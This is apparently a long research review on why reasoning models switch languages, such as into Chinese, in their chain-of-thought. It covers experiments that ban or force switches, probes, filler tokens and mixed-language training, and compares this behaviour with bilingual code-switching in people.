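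The timing was much less clear. Boppana and colleagues looked for sudden changes in the probe's confidence within ten steps of a turning point. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after such a change, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, turning points seemed to come before the changes. The results also depended heavily on the size of the window and the threshold for a change.

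If words like "wait" don't reliably mark when a model's internal answer changes, we shouldn't assume that a switch to Chinese does. Frequent switches might still indicate uncertainty over the trace as a whole. A study of switches would also need a suitable probe, because simple probes that read one token at a time performed close to chance in this experiment.

### Accurate but incomplete traces

A trace can leave out much of the computation without misdescribing it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model calculating √144, which might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a method for square roots and match the problem to similar ones in its training data. The written trace has to present steps one after another, and it may mention only one of these processes.

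Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that some tests wrongly count this incompleteness as unfaithfulness. In one common test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and classify a trace as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the trace doesn't mention it. For some of the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models they tested, more than half of these traces were faithful by other measures.

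Similarly, a Chinese passage could accurately describe one part of the computation while other parts don't appear in the text. The switch to Chinese would then show how the model expressed that part, but it would be weak evidence about which language, if any, the other parts were in.

### Words that help without carrying information

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before each answer, the researchers inserted a sequence of unrelated filler, such as animal names or Fibonacci numbers, that was the same for every problem. Some models became more accurate, by up to 13 percentage points.

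When Qwen3-235B counted variables, animal names worked much better as filler than Fibonacci numbers. Baherwani and colleagues copied activations from the animal names into runs that used Fibonacci numbers. Copying them in layers 0 to 30 of the model's 94 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. Probes also predicted the correct answer better from the activations over the animal names, although this doesn't prove that the model used that information.

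Extra tokens can help even when the model can't use them to work on the problem. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when the researchers prevented it from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest the filler may have changed the model's attention or the positions of later tokens. Some word lists reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy to almost zero, largely because the model stopped answering in the required format.

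A Chinese word could therefore make a model more accurate for reasons unrelated to its meaning, and another word with the same meaning might not help. In ordinary traces, though, meaning seems to matter more. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial traces and found that the gains in accuracy came mainly from relevant content, not from length or a general reasoning style.

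Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to benefit more from filler. Reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to use some filler tokens than others, but any improvement in accuracy did not hold up in testing. A reasoning model could learn to use Chinese words in the same way, even if they don't help it reason.

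## Whether changing language helps the model reach right answers

If the model in the counting puzzle had written "Next" instead of 接下来 and continued in English, it would probably still have answered 1, but one easy puzzle can't show whether switching helps in general. Researchers have tested the effect of switching by blocking it, forcing it, training models to do it, and comparing the scores of traces with and without it.

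### Blocking English in Chinese reasoning

Constrained decoding changes the step between the model's scores and the choice of a token. The software first removes every token that the researcher has banned, and the remaining tokens share the probability in proportion to what they had:

P′(t) = P(t) / Σ P(s),

where the sum runs over the allowed tokens s. With "Next" at 88% and 接下来 at 12%, a ban on Chinese characters raises "Next" to 100%.

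Li and colleagues applied this to QwQ-32B-Preview in two modes. The no-switch mode bans a language, and the forced-switch mode allows only the other language at one chosen position. Because they used greedy decoding, a ban changes nothing until the model would have written a banned token.

With Chinese prompts, the model solved 90.6% of the 500 MATH500 problems when it was free to mix languages. When Li and colleagues banned English, it solved 28 fewer, a drop of 5.6 percentage points. A paired t-test gave p = 0.0017, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the test was two-sided, the p-value implies that about 80 answers changed between right and wrong. Roughly 54 went from right to wrong and 26 from wrong to right, so the ban helped on about a third of the problems where it made a difference.

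On 118 fill-in problems in the style of the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam, the same ban raised accuracy. Li and colleagues think the model is better at these problems in Chinese because its pretraining data would have contained them mostly in Chinese. Without the ban, it scored 87.7% with Chinese prompts and 84.3% with English ones. It still switched to English, which usually helps it but was a disadvantage here.

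We can infer little from either result about the Chinese that users saw in o1's reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview hardly ever switched to Chinese after an English prompt, so banning Chinese there would remove almost nothing.

### Harm from the ban itself

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard ban may lower accuracy on its own. If the English word "undefined" has a probability of 98% and the Chinese tokens share the other 2%, banning English multiplies the Chinese tokens' probabilities by 50, and the model has to continue from a word it would hardly ever have chosen. The model may also lose habits tied to English phrases like "wait a minute".

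The software may also mistakenly block mathematical notation that a Chinese mathematician would use. It treats text inside brackets as mathematics, and elsewhere it exempts single letters and function names. But it has to apply these rules one token at a time, when "A" could still become the triangle "ABC" or the start of an English sentence.

A useful control would be to ban a similar number of common Chinese words that have good Chinese synonyms. If accuracy fell by as much, the loss of English would not be the reason. Training a model to avoid English is gentler than blocking it. When Choo and colleagues trained a model this way, accuracy fell by 2 points, and DeepSeek's consistency reward lowered performance only slightly in its own test. The models and tasks were different, but these smaller losses suggest that some of the 5.6-point drop may come from the ban itself rather than the loss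 of English.

The result also depends on one model. Li and colleagues chose QwQ-32B-Preview because it mixed languages often, and they had few alternatives because developers had trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 to keep to one language. The later QwQ-32B mixed languages in far fewer of its traces, so a ban on mixing might reduce its accuracy less.

### A probe for good and bad switches

Since a ban removes good and bad switches alike, Li and colleagues also tried to tell them apart. They blocked a switch only at the token where it had occurred, then let the model finish. They called the switch beneficial if the answer was right with it and wrong without it, harmful if the reverse was true, and neutral if blocking it didn't change whether the answer was right.

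They also forced switches at points where the model had not switched but both languages were likely. To find these points, they multiplied the entropy of the choice between English and Chinese by the two languages' combined probability. The result is 0.6 bits if each language has a 30% probability, but only 0.04 bits if each has 2%, because the model will then almost certainly write something else, such as a symbol.

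They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the label from activations in five of the model's layers. The probe also received the direction of the switch, the entropy, and whether the switch was natural or forced. During generation, they could use the probe to block a switch predicted to be harmful or force one predicted to be beneficial.

Li and colleagues gave the probe a utility score of +1 for blocking a harmful switch or adding a beneficial one, −1 for blocking a beneficial switch or adding a harmful one, and 0 otherwise. The ± figures are standard deviations over five random splits of the problems into training and test sets.

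| Probe trained on | Tested on | Average utility | Gain in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | MATH500 | 0.0056 ± 0.0029 | 1.62 ± 1.01 |
| Gaokao | Gaokao | 0.00014 ± 0.0040 | 2.92 ± 2.12 |
| MATH500 | Gaokao | −0.0004 | 2.12 |
| Gaokao | MATH500 | 0.0024 | 3.00 |

The average Gaokao utility is indistinguishable from zero, with a standard deviation almost 30 times as large. Li and colleagues estimate that a Chinese prompt leads to about eight potential switches, so multiplying the utility by eight gives a rough forecast of the gain. The forecast is 4.5 points for MATH500 and 0.1 for Gaokao. The actual Gaokao gain was far larger, and the probe trained on MATH500 raised Gaokao accuracy despite a slightly negative utility.

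The Gaokao gains therefore probably did not come from choosing switches well. Each test set contained about 24 Gaokao problems, so one problem was worth about 4 points and the average gain was less than one extra right answer. About two-thirds of the probe's interventions on Gaokao promoted English, which is surprising because banning English had also raised accuracy. Comparing the probe with random interventions at the same rate would show how much of the gain depends on the probe.

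The labels may be mostly noise. In a long trace, changing almost any word can lead to a different answer. Suppose a model has an 87.7% chance of solving each problem, whether or not it switches language at a given point. If you compare one continuation with the switch and one without, the switch will look beneficial about 11% of the time (0.877 × 0.123) and harmful equally often. Li and colleagues labelled 14% of 2,670 Gaokao switches beneficial and 10% harmful. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would make chance labels rarer, but many of the labels could still be due to chance. Sampling several continuations from each point, or adding a control that swaps one Chinese word for another, would make the labels more reliable.

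One of the probe's interventions replaced the Chinese for "elegant" with the English word. Li and colleagues suggest that the switch avoids cultural awkwardness, because calling a solution elegant can sound immodest in Chinese. Avoiding awkwardness might matter to a person, but it's hard to see how it would help a model solve a trigonometry problem.

### Forcing a script

Wang and colleagues used constrained decoding to choose the script of the whole trace, leaving the final answer free. These are the average accuracies of three distilled R1 models, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, on the knights-and-knaves puzzles:

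| Prompt | No control | Prompt's script only | Latin only | Han (Chinese) only | Latin and Han |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

The change was largest for Hindi. Constraining the models to Latin script raised accuracy from 33% to 71% in the 70B model, from 39% to 60% in the 32B model and from 32% to 46% in the 14B model. Part of the gain may come from the models finishing more often. About a quarter of the 70B model's unconstrained Hindi traces never reached an answer, and Wang and colleagues counted them as wrong. But even among the traces that finished, accuracy was only about 45%.

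When these models could choose their script, they used too little Latin script for the best results. They mixed languages in Hindi traces but did much worse than when the software chose the script, so if switching is a strategy here, the models use it badly.

For English, French and Chinese, the models did about as well when restricted to the prompt's own script as with no restriction, and much worse when restricted to the other script. Restricting Chinese traces to Chinese characters lowered average accuracy by only one point, compared with the 5.6-point drop in QwQ-32B-Preview, and the 70B model's accuracy rose from 67% to 69%. The R1 models use less English in Chinese traces, and the puzzles need fewer technical terms, so the restriction affected them less.

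Allowing both Latin and Han generally worked no better than allowing only the better of the two. The one large exception among the other combinations was the 32B model with Arabic prompts, which scored 81% when it could use Arabic and Han, compared with 49% for Latin alone, 45% for Han alone and 37% for Arabic alone. Wang and colleagues had translated the characters' names into Arabic, so perhaps the model reasoned in Chinese and copied the names without having to transliterate them. But the other two models showed no such benefit. Reading the 32B model's traces could show how it used the two scripts.

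### A better language or a better mixture

A mixed trace can do better than a trace in the prompt's language simply because some of it is in a language the model handles better. To show that mixing itself helps, a mixed trace has to beat both languages on their own. If a and b are the accuracies in each language alone and m is the accuracy with mixing, the benefit of mixing is

m − max(a, b).

By this measure, most of the evidence so far shows no benefit. On Hindi puzzles, accuracy averaged 5% in Devanagari, 35% with no script control and 59% in Latin script, so leaving the script uncontrolled scored 24 points below Latin script. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 85.0% of MATH500 in Chinese alone and 90.6% with mixing, but it solved 92.6% when the prompts were in English and it reasoned almost entirely in English. On Gaokao, it did better in Chinese alone than with mixing.

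The MATH500 comparison is imperfect because the English figure comes from English prompts. Reasoning in English about a Chinese question is a different task, and the R1 models lost about 10 points on Chinese puzzles when restricted to Latin script. A fairer test would compare Chinese-only, English-only and mixed reasoning on the same Chinese prompts and allow quotations from the prompt in every condition.

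Mixing could still help if different problems suit different languages. Zhao and colleagues found a 79% overlap between a distilled 32B model's right answers in English and Chinese, which leaves some room for this. If the model did equally well in each language, always choosing the better one for each question would give about 12% more right answers than using either alone. Some of that gain would be luck, since two attempts in the same language would also differ. The model would also have to pick the better language before the answer was available.

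### Korean models trained to mix

The best evidence that mixing two languages can work better than using either one alone comes from Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*. They designed a mixture in which the model reasons mostly in English but keeps names, quotations and key terms in Korean.

Son and colleagues had found that models reasoning in English often mistranslated Korean prompts, especially about Korean culture, and drifted off topic as they lost track of the original wording. Models that reasoned in Korean were worse at reasoning. To get examples that mixed the two languages, the researchers prompted Qwen3-32B to write them and discarded any in which Korean characters made up less than 5% or more than 20% of the text.

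They then fine-tuned two models on English, Korean or mixed traces. They tested the models on Korean language and culture (HAE-RAE Bench), translated mathematics problems (MCLM) and exam questions on many subjects (KMMLU-Redux).

| Model and test | English only | Korean only | Mixed | Benefit of mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B, HAE-RAE | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 | +4.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, MCLM | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 | +7.7 |
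| Gemma-3-4B, KMMLU-Redux | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 | +0.8 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, HAE-RAE | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 | +7.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, MCLM | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 | −3.1 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, KMMLU-Redux | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | +0.4 |

Mixing scored higher in five of the six comparisons, although two of the margins were under a point. The gains on HAE-RAE are the most convincing because they appeared in both models and fit the explanation that a question about a Korean word or custom is easier to keep track of if the word stays in Korean. All six scores on MCLM, the mathematics test, are multiples of 1/129, which suggests that it has 129 problems. If so, mixing gave one model ten more right answers and the other four fewer. Son and colleagues ran each of these tests only once, with random sampling, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

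Son and colleagues (ICLR 2026) also report that nine models trained on 260,000 examples selected from their Korean dataset improved by an average of 18.6 points across nine benchmarks. This result doesn't isolate the effect of language mixing, because the models also learned from a large new collection of problems and long worked solutions.

The mixture in this study also differed greatly from QwQ-32B-Preview's. The researchers decided in advance what each language was for, and the models learned to imitate that pattern. Their results show that a well-designed mixture can help, but not that reinforcement learning finds such a mixture on its own.

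### Lower scores for mixed traces on logic puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded, contrary to Li and colleagues, that language mixing harms reasoning and that developers should penalise it. They trained a 7B Qwen model with reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 English knights-and-knaves puzzles, and its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. They then compared the rewards of responses with and without particular words, and found that responses containing certain words from other languages generally scored lower.

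This is a correlation, and harder puzzles could explain it, since they probably lead to both more mixing and more wrong answers. Suppose a model produced these results:

| Puzzles | Mixed traces, right | Unmixed traces, right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard | 360 of 900 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All | 455 of 1,000 (46%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) |

Mixed traces do better on both easy and hard puzzles but much worse overall, because most of them are attempts at hard puzzles. Comparing several attempts at the same puzzle would control for difficulty.

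The same analysis can't establish a cause, as its results for other words show. Responses with "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average, while those with "reevaluate" scored lower, even though a hyphen doesn't improve a model's reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that the spelling without a hyphen almost never appeared, so its score was based on very few responses.

Chinese words also became more common during training, even though all the training data was in English. Xie and colleagues suggest that some Chinese tokens might produce activations "favorable" under their reward scheme, and propose testing whether even random token switches could help. That idea is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that mixing harms reasoning. The Chinese words may have been useful, or just a harmless habit that grew more common as the model's reasoning improved.

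Li and colleagues object that *Logic-RL* covers only one dataset of puzzles. They tested their ban on language switching on three sets of mathematics problems, including one from the AIME 2024 competition, also with one model. But they intervened on the switching itself, so their result is stronger evidence about cause.

### Which switches go with right answers

Language mixing includes both mistranslated words and carefully quoted ones, and asking whether mixing helps doesn't distinguish between them. Lin and Jurgens instead examined which features of switching are associated with right answers. They did this twice, with different data, and the results partly differed.

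Their first analysis used about 7,000 traces from CORE, the collection from 17 models. A statistical model adjusted for differences between models, datasets, prompt languages and questions, which should reduce the bias from models switching languages more often on hard questions. The second used 80,532 responses from a later fine-tuning study of three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, with prompts in Hindi, Indonesian, Malay, Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba.

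| Feature of the switching | First corpus | Fine-tuning study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words mean what they should in context | More right answers | More right answers (+0.20) |
| Text reads fluently | No clear association | Slightly fewer right answers (−0.08) |
| Dense switching | No clear association | Fewer right answers (−0.15) |
| Bursty switching | Fewer right answers | Slightly more right answers (+0.05) |

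Each number is the change in the log-odds of a right answer when the feature rises by one standard deviation. An increase of 0.20 would raise a 50% chance to 55%, and a decrease of 0.15 would lower it to 46%. Only semantic accuracy had the same clear association in both analyses. The result for burstiness reversed, so the first corpus gives little reason to conclude that irregular switching harms reasoning.

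The largest association in the fine-tuning study was between right answers and responding mostly in English. Compared with responding mostly in the prompt's language, it was associated with an increase of 0.65 on the same scale, which would raise a 50% chance of being right to 66%. This again suggests that using a stronger language helps. Among mixed responses, a more even balance of languages was also associated with right answers (+0.24). Together with the result for dense switching, this suggests that a few long passages in each language work better than constant alternation.

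Semantic accuracy may be a sign of good reasoning rather than a cause of it. A model that understands a Swahili question will probably use the right Swahili words and also find the right answer. More accurate word choice wouldn't necessarily help it answer a question it had misunderstood.

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata et al., 2026) seems to report the opposite effect for density. Mixed-language prompts lowered accuracy by about 11% on average, but models did better when the mixing was denser. This result is about questions written in two languages, while Lin and Jurgens studied models that switched languages on their own after a question in one language. A model could understand densely mixed questions more easily and still reason badly when it switches constantly.

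In their fine-tuning study, Lin and Jurgens also tried to teach models to switch languages better. One version of the training used mixed-language traces from a stronger model, and another used traces in which they had randomly replaced half the English steps with translations. Neither changed the models' switching much, although the first should have worked better if models can learn well-chosen switches by copying them. Training on ordinary translation into English had more effect, even though it included no reasoning. It made switches more semantically accurate and English more dominant, and it raised accuracy in the four lowest-resource languages by 2.26 points.

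The comparison between tasks isn't entirely fair. Every task had a budget of a million tokens, and translations are shorter than reasoning traces, so the models trained on translation saw many more examples and probably had many more updates. When Lin and Jurgens analysed the changes in switching, they couldn't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the task. The gains were also uneven: after translation training, the model Phi-4-Reasoning did slightly worse in all four of these languages on Global MMLU, a set of exam questions. Where scores did improve, the models may have just understood the questions better, with better switching as a side effect.

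### Three meanings of "strategic"

Li and colleagues call language mixing a deliberate strategy. "Strategic" can mean at least three things here, and each needs different evidence.

Switching languages could be strategic in the sense that it helps on average, but whether it helps depends on the model, the problem and the alternative. Results from banning English suggest that switching helps QwQ-32B-Preview on Chinese MATH500 prompts, although the ban itself may have done some harm. Switching didn't help the same model on Gaokao problems. On Hindi puzzles, the R1 models did better with mixed reasoning than with Hindi alone, but far worse than with Latin script alone.

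Language switching could also be strategic in the sense that training selected it. If traces with English earned more reward during RLVR, the model would learn to use more English even if it couldn't judge when English helps. That would explain why QwQ-32B-Preview keeps switching on Gaokao problems, where Chinese works better. But training can also select a habit that merely accompanied good reasoning, so the switching itself may not help.

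The strongest claim would be that the model chooses to switch languages at a particular moment because switching is likely to help there. There is little evidence for this. Li and colleagues' probe, if it works, is evidence against it, because a small network could then improve on the model's own choices. They also describe the model's mixing as suboptimal. Researchers could test the claim by comparing natural switches with forced ones at points where both languages were about equally likely, using several continuations from each. If the model chooses well, its own switches should raise the chance of a right answer more than forced ones do.

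## What code-switching shows about bilingual speakers, and how far the comparison holds

Research has found that bilingual speakers switch languages mid-sentence in regular patterns and often for good reasons, though linguists once dismissed such switching as random or deviant. Studies of language mixing in models have borrowed the term code-switching from this research, along with some of its measures and explanations. However, switching may have different causes in people and models, even when the results look alike.

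### Where speakers switch

*Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL* (Poplack, 1980) reports that 20 Puerto Rican speakers in a bilingual community in New York rarely broke the grammar of either language when they switched. Random switching would have broken it often. Fluent bilinguals switched at many points within a sentence, while less fluent ones switched mostly between sentences, where there is less grammar to get wrong. Poplack concluded that code-switching is a sign of skill.

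Under Poplack's equivalence constraint, bilingual speakers tend to switch languages where the word order around the switch is grammatical in both. The adjective comes before the noun in English "the white house" and after it in Spanish "la casa blanca", so a switch between the noun and the adjective breaks the word order of one language. "The casa white" is wrong in English, and "la white casa" is wrong in Spanish. Under the free morpheme constraint, speakers don't switch between a word and its ending unless they pronounce the word with the sounds of the ending's language. They can say "flipeando", from "flip", with Spanish sounds, but not "runeando" with "run" pronounced as in English.

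Shared word order alone doesn't explain every case. The linguists Belazi, Rubin and Toribio contrasted two sentences about seeing an Italian film. Bilinguals accept "The students habían visto la película italiana" but not "The student had visto la película italiana". The equivalence constraint allows both switches, because English and Spanish both put "had" before "seen".

Other apparent exceptions depend on what counts as a switch. Adjectives usually follow the noun in French, but Poplack and Meechan found that Wolof–French bilinguals nearly always put French adjectives before French nouns when using both in Wolof. Wolof doesn't allow an adjective directly after its noun, so Poplack and Meechan concluded that the speakers had borrowed the words into Wolof, not switched to French. This is plausible, but the constraint becomes hard to test if researchers can reclassify any exception as a borrowing.

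Carol Myers-Scotton proposed a different account in *Duelling Languages* (1993), based largely on Swahili and English in Kenya. In her matrix language model, one language supplies the word order and most of the grammatical parts, and the other supplies content words. For example, "Leo sikucome na books zangu" means "Today I didn't come with my books". It attaches the Swahili prefixes si- and ku- to the English verb "come", and it uses the Swahili order "books my" instead of the English "my books". Both of these features make the sentence difficult for Poplack's two constraints.

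It is also a problem for the simplest version of Myers-Scotton's model, because the -s in "books" is an English grammatical ending. Myers-Scotton later distinguished several kinds of grammatical ending, some of which can come from the other language. Jeff MacSwan argues that mixing needs no special rules, because the ordinary grammars of the two languages already determine which combinations work. In *The second decade (1973–1983)* (2013), Poplack noted that the 1980 paper was still drawing attacks, although it was the most cited in its journal's history. These researchers all agree that switching has a grammar, but they dispute which rules speakers follow.

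### Two languages active at once

Bilinguals seem to activate both languages even when they mean to use only one. Part of the evidence comes from cognates, words with a similar form and meaning in two languages, such as "piano" in English and Spanish. If the other language were inactive, cognates would have no advantage over other words. In *When Language Switching has No Apparent Cost*, bilinguals read sentences and said a target word in each one aloud. Cognates helped them even when the sentences were all in one language, and about as much as when the languages alternated.

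Michael Clyne proposed that words shared by two languages can also trigger a switch. In his account, a name like "California" or a pair like Dutch "smal" and English "small" activates the second language, which makes a switch at the next word more likely. *A Switch is Not a Switch* (Gollan and Goldrick, 2018) cites evidence that bilinguals switch more often next to translations that sound alike. However, a study of Czech–English conversation found no significant effect of trigger words, possibly because the recordings contained too few of them.

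### When switching takes time

Switching languages on command slows people down. In *Bilingual language switching in naming*, Meuter and Allport (1999) had bilinguals name numerals in either their first or second language, in an unpredictable order. They responded more slowly when the language had just changed, and the delay was, surprisingly, longer for switches into their stronger language. A common explanation is that people inhibit the language they aren't using, and the stronger one needs more inhibition, so going back to it takes longer.

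The delay is usually a fraction of a second. In *The Interplay Between Language Form and Concept During Language Switching*, it averaged 87 milliseconds when people named pictures in Chinese and 72 when they named them in English. The difference in delay between stronger and weaker languages isn't very reliable. *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects*, a meta-analysis, notes that many experiments didn't show it even under conditions where researchers expected it.

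Researchers distinguish between two costs, which can have opposite signs:

switching cost = time when the language changes − time when it stays the same, in a mixed block

mixing cost = time when the language stays the same in a mixed block − time in a single-language block

Suppose someone takes 800 milliseconds to name a picture when they have to stay in one language. When they can choose either language, they take 780 milliseconds if they keep to the language of the previous picture and 840 if they change. Switching adds 60 milliseconds, but they are 20 milliseconds faster when they choose to stay in a language than when they have to. If they switch on 35% of the pictures, they average 801 milliseconds, so mixing languages slows them by only 1 millisecond overall.

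Real bilinguals show a similar pattern. De Bruin, Samuel and Duñabeitia (2018), in *Voluntary language switching*, first measured how quickly Spanish–Basque bilinguals could name each of 30 pictures in each language. When the participants could choose, they tended to use Spanish for pictures they were slow to name in Basque, and Basque for those they were slow to name in Spanish. Switching still slowed them down, but they named pictures faster when they could choose the language than when they had to stay in one. When they had to follow cues about which language to use, they lost this benefit and became slower.

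De Bruin and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Gollan and Ferreira (2009), in which Spanish–English bilinguals named pictures in whichever language they chose. Those who were about equally good at both languages switched on 35% of the pictures, and those with a clearly stronger language switched on 24%. Switching still took extra time on average. The second group was faster in their weaker language when they had a choice, partly because they could save it for easy words.

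Bilingual speakers can sometimes switch languages without slowing down. In *Speaking Two Languages for the Price of One*, Kleinman and Gollan (2016) asked English–Spanish bilinguals to name pictures, choosing the easier language for each picture and using it every time that picture came up. When they followed this rule, they could switch languages between pictures without slowing down. When they were free to choose again each time, most were inconsistent and did slow down. The two experiments included 171 students, according to the Association for Psychological Science, which published the research.

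How people switch languages on command isn't a good guide to how they switch in conversation. Blanco-Elorrieta and Pylkkänen (2017), in *Bilingual Language Switching in the Laboratory versus in the Wild*, found no extra activity in the brain's main control regions when people switched spontaneously. However, *Dual-tasking while using two languages* (2023) notes that some studies found voluntary switches just as slow as switches made on command.

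### Words that are hard to predict

To look for the causes of switching in natural speech, Myslín and Levy analysed three hours of conversation among Czech–English bilinguals in California in *Codeswitching and predictability of meaning in discourse* (2015). One speaker says in Czech that a woman is "in need", with those two words in English. The next sentence repeats the idea of needing in Czech and switches to English for the new information, "entertainment".

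To test whether this was a general pattern, they took 725 phrases spoken by the two oldest speakers in which everything before the last word was in Czech. The last word was in English in 253 of them. Eleven other bilinguals then listened to the conversations with the last words replaced by a tone, and guessed each word up to six times, in either language. On average, 25.4% of the listeners guessed the meaning of an English word, compared with 41.9% for a Czech one.

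This difference remained after Myslín and Levy adjusted for word length, part of speech and other likely causes. When the share of listeners who guessed a word was 72 percentage points lower, one speaker's odds of switching were about 5.8 times as high. The other speaker's were 1.8 times as high, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Only part of speech explained more of the switching, and nouns were the most likely to be in English.

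Calvillo, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Surprisal Predicts Code-Switching in Chinese-English Bilingual Text*, replaced the listeners with a simple language model. They measured

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | the four previous words),

so a word with a one-in-eight chance has a surprisal of 3 bits. (The choice of logarithm changes only the units.) Their data came from online forums for Chinese students at three American universities. In one sentence, 洗衣房在 basement, the writer says in Chinese that the laundry room is in the basement but uses the English word for "basement".

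Calvillo and colleagues had bilinguals translate the English words into Chinese, because a model trained on Chinese would assign high surprisal to any English word, making the result meaningless. They matched each of 1,476 translated sentences with a grammatically similar sentence that contained no switch, and compared the surprisal of the words at the same grammatical position. A two-standard-deviation rise in surprisal increased the odds of a switch by about 45%, which would turn a 50% chance into 59%. Switches were also more common at longer words and in longer sentences.

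Uncertainty about the next word, measured as entropy, didn't predict switching. Calvillo and colleagues point out that speakers already know what they want to say. Someone writing about a basement isn't choosing among rooms, even though the words so far may leave "basement", "kitchen" and "garage" all possible.

### Difficulty or a signal to the listener

One explanation for these results is that speakers switch because an unexpected word is hard to produce. Calvillo and colleagues suggest that a demanding sentence leaves less mental effort for suppressing the other language. Another explanation, which Myslín and Levy favour, is that speakers switch to help the listener. A word in the less-used language stands out, so it can alert the listener to something important or unexpected.

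Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2026) conclude in *Code-switching in text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design* that ease of production can't be the only reason for switching to English. If it were, the English words should be easier than the Chinese words they replaced. To test this, the researchers also translated the forum sentences entirely into English. On average, the Chinese words at the switches had a surprisal 4.4 bits above that of ordinary Chinese words, while the English words the writers had actually used were 11.2 bits above ordinary English words. The difference went in the same direction in 6,171 utterances of recorded speech. The researchers don't claim to have proved that speakers were signalling.

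Their measure of ease has weaknesses. The models for the forum text were trained on Wikipedia, which may not reflect how often a student in Pittsburgh reads and says "basement" in English. The result held when the researchers removed rental terms and other specialised words to address this, but the remaining words could have the same problem. Also, most of the switched words were nouns, while the English average included very predictable words like "the" and "of". Chinese has no articles, so its average is probably less affected. Comparing nouns only with other nouns would be a fairer test.

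A switch can also help the listener without the speaker intending it. *Expecting the unexpected*, an eye-tracking study by Tomić and Valdés Kroff (2022), found that readers use a switch as a cue that something unexpected is coming, according to Bhattacharya and van Schijndel. Readers could learn this cue even if writers switched only for their own convenience.

Whether bilingual speakers switch languages also depends on who is listening. The older Czech speakers' odds of switching to English were about 2.9 times as high when the younger participants, who spoke more English, were present. People also switch to show that they belong to a group or to distance themselves from an embarrassing subject.

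### Arithmetic and thinking without words

Most code-switching research is about talking, but a reasoning trace is supposed to help solve a problem. Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin studied language and calculation in *Language and Number* (2001) by teaching Russian–English bilinguals new facts, some of them arithmetic, in one language and testing them in both. The participants retrieved exact numbers better in the language they were trained in. The language made no difference for approximate numbers or for facts that didn't involve numbers.

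Tiezhen Wang's comparison of o1 with a bilingual who prefers to do sums in Chinese has some support. A person who learned multiplication tables in Chinese may recall them more quickly in Chinese. But needing a particular language to recall some facts is different from needing language to think.

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that people don't need language for most reasoning. The brain's language areas respond little when people do arithmetic or logic problems. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to use language, can still do both. If this is right, the languages a person mixes in speech may show very little about how that person reasons, even when the mixing is orderly.

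### What carries over to models

Lexical gaps are the easiest parallel to draw. Bilinguals switch when a word comes to mind more easily in the other language, and QwQ-32B-Preview uses English technical terms in Chinese reasoning traces. Lin and Jurgens also compare models' tendency to translate prompts into better-resourced languages with compensatory code-switching, in which people use a stronger language to make up for a weaker one. These similarities don't require a shared mechanism, since models could have learned some of the pattern from human writing.

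Difficulty is harder to compare. People may switch more in demanding sentences because they have less effort to spare for control, but a standard Transformer does a similar amount of computation for every token, so a demanding sentence doesn't leave it with less for control. Uncertainty over the next token is a better counterpart. Marchisio and colleagues found that entropy was higher where Command R slipped into English, whereas entropy didn't predict switching in the Chinese forum posts. These results are compatible because Command R's entropy was measured from the model producing the text, while the forum study used a separate model that had no access to what the writers wanted to say.

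Triggering may be stronger in models than in people, since every token a model writes becomes input to the next step. Mathematical notation could act as a trigger. A Chinese trace full of variables like x and function names like "sin" contains many tokens that are also common in English text. If these tokens make English more likely, replacing x and y with 甲 and 乙, characters that Chinese writers sometimes use as labels, should reduce switching. Triggering by notation would also help explain why models mix languages more in technical subjects.

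Grammar provides a more direct comparison. QwQ-32B-Preview's phrase "the ratio of 相似 triangles" fits the equivalence constraint, because both English and Chinese put "similar" before "triangles". In its sentence about division by zero, "undefined" comes straight after 会 ("will"), where English would need "will be". That switch fits the matrix language model better, because Chinese supplies the grammar and English supplies a content word. No account of human switching fits the Latin letters that a damaged Llama 2 put inside the Chinese name for Everest.

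Models are less like bilingual speakers in which languages they mix. People often mix languages spoken in the same region, which doesn't help explain why models reason in Chinese about Arabic questions.

### What does not carry over

A speaker can switch languages to help a listener, but the basic RLVR reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning trace. Human raters influence other stages of training, where they discourage mixing.

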